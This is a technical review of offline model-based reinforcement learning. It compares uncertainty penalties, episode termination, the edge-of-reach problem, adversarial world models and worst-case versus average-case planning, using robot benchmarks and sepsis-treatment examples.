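The penalty mattered most when the task required behavior missing from the data. In one test, Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated two-legged robot running and rewarded it for jumping as well. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, and the same method without a penalty averaged −981, with very large differences between runs. In another test, a four-legged robot that had only run straight ahead had to run at an angle:

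| Angle | Best recorded run | MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | 839 | −503 |

So the model did support some extrapolation, but it failed when the new task moved too far from the records.

### Ending the episode in unfamiliar regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead. A state-action pair counts as known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the return from HALT is about −100, the worst possible if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

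For rewards between −R and R, perfect planning and a known distribution of starting states, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

4γRα / (1 − γ)² + 2R E[γ^T] / (1 − γ),

where T is the step at which the best policy would first take an unknown action. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the right part is about 167 if that happens at step 18 and 1.3 if it happens at step 500. Returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is almost useless when the best treatment requires an early departure from the record. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The left part is also demanding, since an error of α = 0.001 already contributes about 40.

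In practice, nobody can guarantee the error bound α for a neural network, so MOReL treats a state-action pair as unknown when the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a threshold that the user has to choose.

MOPO lets a policy take a few uncertain steps, with a reward penalty, and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the episode at the first unknown step. On twelve D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL, 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. Later papers give MOPO an average of 70.3 on a newer version of the same datasets, so scores from different papers shouldn't be compared directly. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the penalty and the early ending can be combined.

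The reward given at the end of an episode also affects how pessimistic the method is. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the episode with a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one. That is pessimistic if rewards are never negative. But in a sepsis problem where the only reward is −1 for a death, ending at 0 in an unfamiliar state would earn the same return as survival, which could push the policy toward such states.

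### How the penalty weight decides the policy

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.5 for an unseen action, and a reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05 for a recorded one. Subtracting λ times the uncertainty gives penalized rewards of 1.0 − 0.5λ and 0.6 − 0.05λ, which are equal at λ = 0.4/0.45 ≈ 0.89.

With λ = 0.5, the unseen action scores 0.75 and the recorded one 0.575, so the policy chooses the unseen action. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.50 and 0.55, so it chooses the recorded one. Both weights fall within the range that Yu and colleagues used. If the unseen action really gives a reward of 1.0, the policy with λ = 1 gets 0.4 less at that step than it could have. If the unseen action really gives 0, the policy with λ = 0.5 gets 0.6 less. We can't tell from the recorded data which is the case, so the weight is an assumption about how wrong the model may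 be per unit of estimated uncertainty.

A weight that works for one problem also needs adjustment before it is used on another. Doubling all the rewards moves the switching point from 0.89 to 1.78, and changing the units of a state variable changes u. For tasks where a robot sees only camera images, *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) uses a different measure of uncertainty and a default weight of 10.

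The penalty weight and the rollout length also need to be chosen together. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) found that much longer rollouts usually improved results if the penalty was also larger. The best settings in its search were very different from the hand-tuned ones in earlier methods.

### What ensemble disagreement measures

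Many methods estimate uncertainty from *ensemble disagreement*, the spread of predictions among networks trained on the same data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it as

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²,

where f_m is the prediction of network m, M is the number of networks and μ is their average prediction.

Suppose five networks predict a patient's blood pressure after an untried treatment as 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82. Their disagreement, measured as variance, is 2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the true value is 60, the average prediction is off by 20 despite the small disagreement. If the networks instead predict 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 and the true value is 80, the disagreement is 200 even though the average is correct.

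*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the relationship for groups of AI judges, and the algebra applies to any ensemble. If each of J members has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The expected squared error of the average prediction is σ² minus the disagreement. With five members and σ² = 100, independent errors give a disagreement of 80 and a squared error of 20. At a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 8 and the squared error rises to 92. Adding members would then barely reduce the squared error, because averaging can't remove an error that all the members share.

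Outside the data, networks with the same design are likely to share errors, as the ReLU networks did on the parabola.

There is evidence that disagreement can work well. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), disagreement on inputs covered by the data fell by a factor of 7 to 8 during training, while disagreement on uncovered inputs ended 27.8 times higher than on covered ones. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robot's world model and found that disagreement had a correlation of at least 0.58 with error even among predictions at the same depth, so it does not merely rise with rollout length. But a correct ranking is not enough for setting a penalty, because λ multiplies the size of the uncertainty, not its rank.

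Other results are worse. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error of 0.68 near the behavior of a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 for random behavior. The correlation weakened when either the starting situation or the later actions were less familiar. *UNIQ* (2026), which uses disagreement among value estimates to set its pessimism, calls an ensemble's spread a reliable proxy in regions unseen during training, but this is hard to accept as a general rule given the 0.03 correlation.

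Lu and colleagues tested whether uncertainty measures still track model error when policies exploit the model. They trained policies without a penalty, selected those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the imagined steps in the true simulator. For the one-legged Hopper, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.79, the same as on ordinary data from other policies. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, it fell from 0.82 to 0.61. They also found that the useful measures could indicate high certainty far from the data. This is correct if the model extrapolates well there, but dangerous if the networks agree only because they share a bias.

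*Wrong Together* (2026) examined errors shared by models that simulate people, comparing their predictions of how people in different countries answer questions with real answers. Disagreement between the models was better at identifying wrong differences between two estimates than wrong levels, perhaps because some of the shared error cancels in a difference. After the study set aside the fifth of differences with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the remaining differences were still invalid. Outside evidence reduced the error in the levels. The study used real answers from seven countries to estimate the bias for each question, and subtracting that bias lowered the average error in other countries from 0.194 to 0.129. For an untried treatment, the equivalent evidence would be outcomes from patients who received it.

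### Why a perfect model can make training fail

If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model would solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The true simulator leaves no uncertainty to penalize, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and similar methods are all zero and the methods become identical.

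Replacing the learned model with the true one lowered the score by more than 80% on five of nine D4RL datasets. For example, MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method, scored 87.7 with the learned model and 7.2 with the true one on a dataset from a moderately skilled two-legged walker.

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. Suppose a rollout goes from a recorded state A to B and then to D, and stops. The critic updates its values for A and B, and bootstrapping makes the target for B depend on the value of D. But the critic updates D's own value only if another rollout reaches D before its last step. Some states are too far from the recorded ones for that to happen under any policy.

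They call such a state *edge-of-reach*. For a deterministic model, a rollout length k and a set of starting states, a state is edge-of-reach if

- some policy can reach it at step k, and
- no policy can reach it at any of the steps 1 to k − 1.

In the sepsis problem with five-step rollouts, such a state could be a condition that develops only after 20 hours of withheld fluid from any recorded state. The critic can assign it an arbitrarily high value, and no later update will correct it. An error of ε at the last step adds γ^(k−t) ε to the value at step t, so with γ = 0.99 almost all of the error reaches the start of a five-step rollout. The policy then favors actions that lead toward the overestimated state. The same feedback loop occurs with untried actions in a fixed dataset, except that here the critic has no training data for any action in the state.

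The size of the Q-values supports this explanation. During training without a penalty, they grew beyond 10^10. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of r per step is worth 100r in total, so Q-values that large would require predicted rewards of around 10^8 per step. The rewards the policy collected in the model stayed below 10, so inflated reward predictions can't explain the growth. On three datasets, these rewards averaged 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96, compared with 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96 under the true dynamics.

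Sims and colleagues also built a small test with an exact model, in which a point moves around a plane. The point starts anywhere in a central square, and a full episode lasts 30 steps, but rollouts stop after 10. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then started moving toward places it had never tried, and eventually it went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. Training succeeded when the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled.

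This experiment is strong evidence that missing updates alone can ruin training. It doesn't show that model errors are harmless in general, because world models of these simulated robots are very accurate over a few steps, unlike the model that predicted a successful grasp when the robot had missed the cube. Sims and colleagues accept that missing updates and model errors may occur together in other settings.

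The finding also changes how to read MOPO's results. On the task of running at 30 degrees, MOPO scored 2,531 with its penalty and 19 without it, which Yu and colleagues took as evidence that model uncertainty has to be considered. But a penalty that grows with distance from the data also discourages visits to edge-of-reach states, so the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty helped by limiting exploitation of model errors or by reducing the effect of missing value updates. On three datasets, Sims and colleagues found moderate correlations, from 0.27 to 0.49, between MOPO's penalty and the uncertainty of the values. The missing-updates explanation of why penalties worked is therefore less certain than the failure with the true model.

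### Correcting the values with RAVL

The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, *Reach-Aware Value Learning* or RAVL, drops the penalty on the model and trains N critics instead. Every critic learns from the same target:

r + γ min Q_i(s′, π(s′)), over the critics i = 1 to N.

The critics give similar values for states they update often, so taking the minimum changes little there. Their values spread out at edge-of-reach states, where they have no common data. If ten critics give values between 49 and 51 for a familiar state and between 20 and 90 for an edge-of-reach state, the target uses 49 for the first and 20 for the second.

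RAVL used 10 critics on all but one dataset, which needed 30. It also includes a term that keeps the critics from becoming too similar, because taking the minimum of their value estimates helps only if at least one critic doesn't share the overestimate.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
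| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

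"Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data from all of that policy's training up to that point, and "medium-expert" data from both a partly trained policy and an expert one. Replacing the learned model with the true one raises RAVL's average score from 93.8 to 96.0 but lowers MOBILE's from 96.7 to 38.5. HalfCheetah was hardly affected on two of its three datasets, so the failure depends on the task as well as the rollout length.

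With a learned model, RAVL averages 77.3 when three datasets of random behavior are included, below MOBILE at 80.0 and above MOPO at 70.3. EDAC, which takes a similar minimum over critics but uses no world model, averages 76.0. RAVL's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model being uncertain. On tasks with camera images, it averages 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it was built on, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. RAVL also scored higher on these tasks with an uncertainty penalty than without one, so it can be combined with a penalty.

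### Models built for full-length rollouts

Rollouts that last as long as real episodes have no artificial cutoff, but most models can't predict that far. In *ADM-v2*, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) extended MOPO's rollouts to the full 1,000 steps of the D4RL tasks, and MOPO's average score over twelve datasets fell from 70.3 to 36.5.

Their model takes a state and a sequence of up to m actions and predicts the state after each action without using its own predictions as input. After m steps, it starts again from a predicted state. With m = 8, a rollout of 1,000 steps restarts about 125 times, whereas an ordinary model uses its own output as input at almost every step.

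Lin and colleagues prove that the resulting bound on the error in a policy's return is tighter than the bound for a one-step model if the largest error of any direct prediction is less than (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ) times the one-step error. For γ = 0.99 and m = 8, that factor is about 7.7. They checked this condition on recorded data, so it may not hold for the actions a new policy takes.

The model also measures uncertainty without an ensemble. It predicts the same future state from m different earlier states, and the spread among those predictions determines the penalty. On one Hopper dataset, this measure correlated at 0.93 with the model's error, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary ensemble. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure satisfies MOPO's condition. But the condition requires the scaled uncertainty to exceed the error for every state and action, and even a very high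 correlation does not rule out exceptions, which a policy may find.

| Method | Rollouts | D4RL average | NeoRL average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | short | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| MOPO | full length | 36.5 | 32.4 |
| MOBILE | short | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| MOREC | short | 83.7 | 70.3 |
| ADM, the earlier version | short | 81.0 | 64.0 |
| ADM, the earlier version | full length | 56.4 | 47.8 |
| ADM-v2 | full length | 87.6 | 79.0 |

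NeoRL is another benchmark of recorded robot data. Among the models that Lin and colleagues compared on four D4RL datasets, ADM-v2 was the only one whose scores improved consistently as rollouts grew from 10 to 1,000 steps. So longer rollouts help if the model is accurate enough to support them. (NEUBAY, another recent method, uses long rollouts without any penalty.)

These robots follow smooth and nearly predictable physics. A patient's condition over several days depends on many factors missing from the record, so ADM-v2's results don't show that a model could predict it over a comparable number of steps.

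### Training the model against the policy

Another group of methods replaces the penalty with adversarial training. These methods train the policy to maximize its return and the model to minimize that return while still fitting the data. RAMBO, introduced by Marc Rigter and colleagues in 2022, alternates between training the policy and training the model.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows only models whose KL divergence from the best-fitting model, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs, is at most ε. Its method, ROMBRL, treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, so each policy update accounts for how the model will respond. RAMBO's alternating updates ignore that response.

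The limit on the adversary applies only to recorded pairs. In a table with a separate entry for each pair, the adversary could give an untried treatment the worst possible outcome without violating the limit, so the method would rule out that treatment. In a network, as with CQL's penalty, a change for an untried treatment also affects similar recorded ones, so the network's inductive bias determines how much the adversary can worsen predictions for the untried one. The guarantee for ROMBRL contains a concentrability coefficient, and it gives no useful bound if the best policy depends on pairs where the data can't reveal that a model is wrong.

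Adversarial training can also be too pessimistic. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that slight changes to RAMBO's settings can cause it to severely underestimate Q-values and make training unstable. In the comparison by Sims and colleagues, RAMBO averages 67.7 over twelve D4RL datasets. It scores 77.9 on HalfCheetah medium, above MOBILE's 74.6, but only 56.7 on Walker2d medium-expert, where MOBILE scores 115.2.

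Qiao and colleagues instead train the model to predict next states whose values are close to the lowest in an adjustable range around the expected state. A narrow range makes the model only slightly pessimistic. They report that this method significantly outperforms RAMBO on D4RL and NeoRL, and is at least competitive with the leading methods on datasets where RAMBO usually does poorly.

The main reason to accept the extra complexity is robustness to noise. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the robots' movements, with a standard deviation of 5% of each change in state, leading offline methods performed worse. ROMBRL did best on twelve noisy D4RL tasks and three simulated tasks of controlling a fusion reactor. Without noise, it performed about as well as the leading methods.

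### Telling model error from missing value updates

Shorter rollouts reduce compounding error but leave more states at the edge of reach, while longer rollouts do the reverse, so it helps to find out which problem is present before changing the length.

Q-values above the highest return that the rewards allow are a known warning sign in Q-learning. Here they suggest a problem with the critic's updates, because the rewards predicted by the model could not add up to such values. Q-values below that limit can still reflect errors in the model, the critic, or both. The safe horizon doesn't show which is at fault, because it accounts only for the model's errors and assumes that returns are calculated correctly.

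| | Model error | Missing value updates |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The model predicts rewards or events that don't happen in reality, and imagined returns are too high even when added up directly from the rewards | Q-values keep growing far beyond what the sampled rewards can add up to, although those rewards look normal |
| Test without a simulator | Feed recorded actions to the model and compare its rollouts with the recorded states; this can miss errors on untried actions | Compare the largest Q-values with the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, and look for states that appear at the end of rollouts but never earlier |
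| Test with a simulator | Replay the policy's imagined actions and compare the next states and rewards | Replace the model with the simulator but keep the rollout length; if training still fails, lengthen the rollouts and see whether it recovers |
| Remedy | Improve the model, penalize uncertain steps, end rollouts in unfamiliar regions or shorten them | Take the minimum over several critics, as RAVL does, or lengthen the rollouts if the model is accurate enough |

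## Choosing between worst-case and average-case planning

Uncertainty penalties, early termination and adversarial models all lower the scores of actions that the data barely cover. This protects a policy from unexpectedly bad outcomes, but throughout deployment, the policy also passes up untried actions that would have worked better. The alternative is to weigh good and bad possibilities by their probabilities and let the policy adapt once it sees the results of its actions.

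### Two objectives for the same data

Let J(π, m) be the expected return of policy π if model m is correct. Worst-case planning considers every model that fits the data and picks the policy with the highest minimum:

max over π of [ min over m of J(π, m) ].

Average-case planning, also called Bayesian planning, starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it on the dataset D. It then picks the policy with the highest average:

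max over π of [ Σ P(m | D) J(π, m), over all models m ].

Suppose 60% of patients recover under the usual treatment, and nobody has tried the alternative. Among the models that fit the records, those with a total probability of 90% predict that 80% of patients would recover under the alternative, and the rest predict 20%. The average is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, so average-case planning picks the alternative. The lowest prediction is 20%, so worst-case planning stays with the usual treatment.

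Most of the methods covered so far are versions of worst-case planning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* proves that limiting the maximum in a Q-learning target to recorded actions amounts to assuming that any unrecorded action is followed by the lowest possible reward forever. Subtracting a penalty is a softer version, in which an adversary chooses the model that minimizes an action's value plus α times the model's KL divergence from a reference model. This lowers the action's value by roughly the variance of the next state's value divided by 2α.

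### Why an average-case policy needs a memory

When the environment is a known Markov decision process, the best policy needs only the current state. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) show in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that this is no longer true when the data are consistent with several models. The average-case objective equals the expected return in an imaginary game where each episode begins with a secret draw of one model from the posterior. The agent's observations during the episode are evidence about which model was drawn, so the best action depends on both the state and the current probabilities of the models. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that uses only the state can do far worse than one that also uses these probabilities, however pessimistic the state-only policy is.

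In one of their examples, an agent must leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which door it is, but the agent has learned to read such pictures from limited data. If it gives the left door a 60% probability, a policy that always picks the most likely door gets out 60% of the time and otherwise pushes the same locked door until the episode ends. A policy with memory can rule out each door that fails to open, so it needs at most four attempts.

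Their algorithm, APE-V, trains an ensemble of value functions and weights them equally at the start of each episode. It then lowers the weight of any value function that fits the observed rewards and transitions poorly, and the policy receives the weights as an additional input. In the room with locked doors, APE-V often succeeded even when only one value function in the ensemble classified the picture correctly.

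The gains were smaller elsewhere. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version. After training on 200 mazes, it solved 31%, compared with 23%. The improvement on D4RL was minor, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to datasets that rarely leave several distinct strategies plausible. APE-V also used a pessimistic method to train its value functions on D4RL, so those scores aren't a clean comparison of the two objectives.

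### A slot machine with one untried arm

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares the objectives on a slot machine with two arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm A, which pays half the time, and none of arm B. After training, the agent gets 100 pulls per episode.

A worst-case planner must consider that arm B might never give a reward, so it pulls arm A forever and gets an average reward of 0.5. A large enough uncertainty penalty has the same effect, because the ensemble's predictions differed about ten times as much for arm B as for arm A.

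Suppose an agent considers every payout rate for arm B between 0 and 1 equally likely. If it could learn the true rate without using any pulls, it would stay with arm A in half the cases, earning 0.5 per pull, and switch to arm B in the other half, earning 0.75 per pull on average. Its overall average would be 0.625 per pull.

In reality the agent has to learn the rate by pulling the arm. One simple plan is to pull arm B ten times and stay with it if it paid at least six times. Over 100 pulls, this plan averages 0.602 under the same prior. If arm B pays only 1% of the time, the plan averages 0.451, about 0.05 less than never trying it. If arm B pays 99% of the time, the plan averages 0.99.

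The whole gain comes from remembering the results. Under this prior, a policy without memory averages 0.5 whichever arm it pulls, because arm B's expected rate is also 0.5.

The trained agents were tested with arm B paying between 1% and 99% of the time. When arm B was worse than arm A, the average-case agent earned slightly less than the heavily penalized agent because it briefly tried arm B. When arm B was better, the average-case agent earned clearly more because the heavily penalized agent never left arm A.

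The agent has strong reason to experiment in this problem, because a bad pull loses at most one unit of reward and it can always go back to arm A.

### Long rollouts instead of penalties

The same paper applies average-case planning to simulated robots with an algorithm called NEUBAY. Without a penalty, nothing stops the critic from overestimating the value of states that appear only at the end of short rollouts (the edge-of-reach problem), so NEUBAY uses much longer rollouts.

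For a rollout of H steps, the estimated value of the first action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q,

where the rewards come from the world model and Q is the critic's estimate for the final step. Suppose the critic overestimates Q by 100 and γ = 0.99. The error in the first action's value is then 95 with a 5-step rollout, 53 with 64 steps, 8 with 256 steps and 0.6 with 512 steps. The estimate relies more on predicted rewards and less on the critic, which helps only if the model's own errors stay small.

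NEUBAY uses layer normalization in the world model to limit how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting state grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Without this normalization, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests. NEUBAY also stops a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. On 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

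NEUBAY draws a network from an ensemble of 100 and, unlike MBPO, keeps it for the whole rollout, because the average-case objective assumes that one hidden model governs the whole episode. The actor and critic are recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the history from step to step.

Performance depended heavily on rollout length. Lowering the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset shortened rollouts to roughly 1–10 steps, and Q-values rose far above the returns the policies achieved. The average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

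With long rollouts, NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these leads were statistically significant. In the table, "among the best" means not significantly below the top score.

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random behavior | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality with moderate coverage, such as an agent's training history | 7 | 5 |
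| Medium quality with narrow coverage, such as repeated runs of one policy | 15 | 3 |

The best worst-case method still had a higher average score than NEUBAY in every group of tasks. The difference was small on D4RL's walking and running tasks (83.6 against 80.1) but large in the mazes (64.9 against 28.8). The researchers also tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running the policies in the real environment, which is common in such comparisons.

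Average-case planning does not fully explain NEUBAY's successes. Removing the memory lowered the D4RL average only from 80.1 to 75.8 and raised the NeoRL average from 64.7 to 66.8. Adding a mild uncertainty penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at 80.4. On these tasks, long rollouts mattered much more than the choice of objective.

Individual datasets were more sensitive. On data from a partly trained one-legged robot, the mild penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the four mazes where NEUBAY had some success, the same penalty lowered the average score from 43.2 to 3.2, and removing the memory lowered it to 1.3.

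### Where the probabilities come from

Worst-case planning needs a set of plausible models, while average-case planning also needs a probability for each one. For an untried action, those probabilities come from the prior, which may never be corrected by the recorded data, as in the lever example.

NEUBAY treats the 100 networks as equally likely samples from the posterior, although it states no explicit prior and the networks differ mainly in their random starting weights. In the slot machine example, each network has a separate input for each arm, and the input for arm B is always zero in the training data. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weights attached to that input, so the predictions for arm B depend partly on those weights' random starting values. Drawing these values from a wider range would probably have widened the "posterior" for arm B. Choosing the networks that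 are most accurate on held-out data can't correct this, because those data contain only arm A.

The NEUBAY paper defends ensembles by citing evidence that they capture several distinct explanations of the data, and that their disagreement remains informative when the data change. It also reports that the average D4RL score rose from 65.9 with 5 networks to 80.1 with 100. The paper further argues that disagreement doesn't have to be accurate at every step, because NEUBAY uses it only to decide when to stop a rollout. The rank correlation between disagreement and the model's error was below 0.6 in 5 of 18 tests, but the stopping threshold still cut off the regions with severe errors.

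That is a good defense of the stopping rule, but it doesn't justify the probabilities. The stopping rule also limits how much NEUBAY can learn about untried actions. The slot machine experiment didn't use the rule. If it had, the high disagreement about arm B would have ended every rollout at the first pull of that arm, and the critic would have had to guess the value of everything that followed. The experiment is therefore evidence for the average-case objective but not for the full algorithm.

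A theorem in the paper shows that an average-case policy can beat a worst-case one by a definite margin. The proof constructs one problem that favors the average-case policy and assumes that the posterior gives the true model some probability. Whether either condition holds for a hospital dataset probably can't be checked.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for the average-case approach in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but they describe ensemble disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty and reliable uncertainty estimates as an open problem. They suggest taking the prior from a large model pretrained on systems with many kinds of dynamics. This could help if some of those systems resemble the target system, but someone would still have to show that they do.

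Worst-case planning has a similar weakness when it uses an ensemble instead of the full set of models. In the earlier blood pressure example, the five networks made similar wrong predictions, and even the lowest was 18 points too high.

### The danger of learning by trial

An average-case policy can correct a mistake only if it can still act afterwards. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose value converges to the best still possible. They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause or undergo the event, or reach a point after which it is no longer accessible.

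If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the agent *incapacitated* in the second case, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself.

The proof first shows that to be optimal in every computable environment, the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tries some sequence 50 times and never again. There is another computable environment that looks identical up to that point, but in which the 51st attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent would never find out, so it would always fall short of the best value there. But if each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and 1,000 attempts at most about 1 in 23,000.

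The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's guarantee covers every computable environment, so it can't rule out any of them in advance.
- The true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption. Without it, an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring and still be optimal.
- For destruction to be certain, opportunities for it must keep recurring in recognizable situations, with a probability of success that stays above some fixed level. If they stop recurring, the agent counts as incapacitated.

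A similar theorem applies to weakly optimal agents, such as those based on Thompson sampling, if the opportunities recur often enough. Both results are asymptotic and don't give a time by which the agent will be destroyed.

The theorems don't apply to an agent that maximizes its average return under a posterior, because such an agent, like AIXI, may stop exploring when another trial no longer seems worth the risk. This protection depends on how accurate the posterior is. If none of the 100 networks predicts that an untried drug can kill, the average return for trying it doesn't account for that risk.

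How long the memory lasts also matters. APE-V resets its weights at the start of every episode, and NEUBAY's policy also adapts only within an episode. If an episode is one patient's stay, the policy keeps nothing it learned from that patient when the next one arrives. Suppose it tests an untried drug on every new patient with a single dose, and the drug kills 10% of them. After 1,000 patients, about 100 will have died from the same experiment. Ni and colleagues recommend evaluating policies over several episodes, with a memory that carries over between them, and note that existing benchmarks rarely test improvement across episodes.

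Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose the next actions when the expected information gain is higher. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. The method's safety depends on the mentor, and Mentee isn't guaranteed to find a better treatment if the mentor never tries one.

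### Which objective to use

The first consideration in choosing between worst-case and average-case planning should be whether harm can be reversed. If a single trial can cause permanent harm, worst-case planning is the better default, even if the data are poor. A treatment plan with a high average score across models can still give a patient a fatal dose.

If mistakes are reversible, the choice then depends on whether the policy may change its behavior after deployment. A hospital might approve a network only if its weights stay fixed, but a recurrent policy with fixed weights can still adapt to what it has observed. If the rules instead require the same action in the same state every time, average-case planning loses its main advantage, as it did for the slot-machine policy without a memory.

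Data quality matters most when the agent can adapt. With poor data, an untried action is more likely to be better than the recorded ones. Narrow data from competent people make this less likely and also make the world model harder to trust.

| Mistakes | Adaptation after deployment | Data | Suggested objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Allowed or not | Any | Worst case, with people deciding on any trial of a new action |
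| Reversible | Not allowed | Any | Worst case, unless outside evidence supports the prior |
| Reversible | Allowed | Low quality, or moderate coverage | Average case, with a memory and long rollouts |
| Reversible | Allowed | Narrow coverage of competent behavior | Worst case, or average case with a mild penalty |

A less pessimistic policy can be preferable if it will be retrained later. Ni and colleagues warn that if offline training gives an action almost no probability, the policy may rarely try it during later online training and so may never learn that it works. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary and note that users can adjust its strength after deployment.

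The objective can differ between actions. On a sepsis ward, a policy might be allowed to try small changes in the fluid rate, which a nurse can reverse within minutes, while worst-case limits apply to large doses of the blood-pressure drug. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which actions need those limits, because a dataset with no examples of an action can't show whether its effects are reversible.

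## Testing untried actions and collecting the missing data

The most direct way to test an assumption about an untried action is to take the action, in reality or in an accurate simulator. Even a modest number of trials can show whether a world model predicts the effects of actions or only what usually happens next. The standard test, accuracy on held-out records, can't show this.

### Why held-out accuracy is the wrong test

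Suppose the doctors on a ward give fluid to every patient with low blood pressure, and the pressure returns to normal within four hours in 80% of them. One model predicts an 80% chance of recovery with fluid and 20% without it. Another predicts 80% with or without fluid. The two are equally accurate on any number of held-out patients, because all of those patients got fluid. But a planner that used the second model would calculate no benefit from giving it.

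Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove this for any record in which the behavior policy π always takes the same action in a given context. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who studied extrapolation in ReLU networks.) For any predictor f(x, a) of an outcome from a context x and an action a, define

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which depends only on the context. Every recorded action equals π(x), so h and f make the same predictions on the record and have the same error. Fitting one action per context therefore doesn't require a model to separate the alternatives. A trained network may still do so, because it can learn about an action from related contexts.

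When the data include pairs of actions with different outcomes in the same context, a predictor can't ignore the action without increasing its loss. If one action succeeded and the other failed, a predictor that ignores actions must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 1/2, which gives a logarithmic loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that uses the action can get close to zero. If 50 such pairs make up a tenth of the examples, they add at least 0.069 to the average loss per example of a predictor that ignores actions.

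Most real records contain some variation in actions, but a model trained on camera images can still ignore it with little increase in prediction error. Most of an image stays the same from one moment to the next, so a model that predicts no change may have a tiny error even though it gives every plan the same score.

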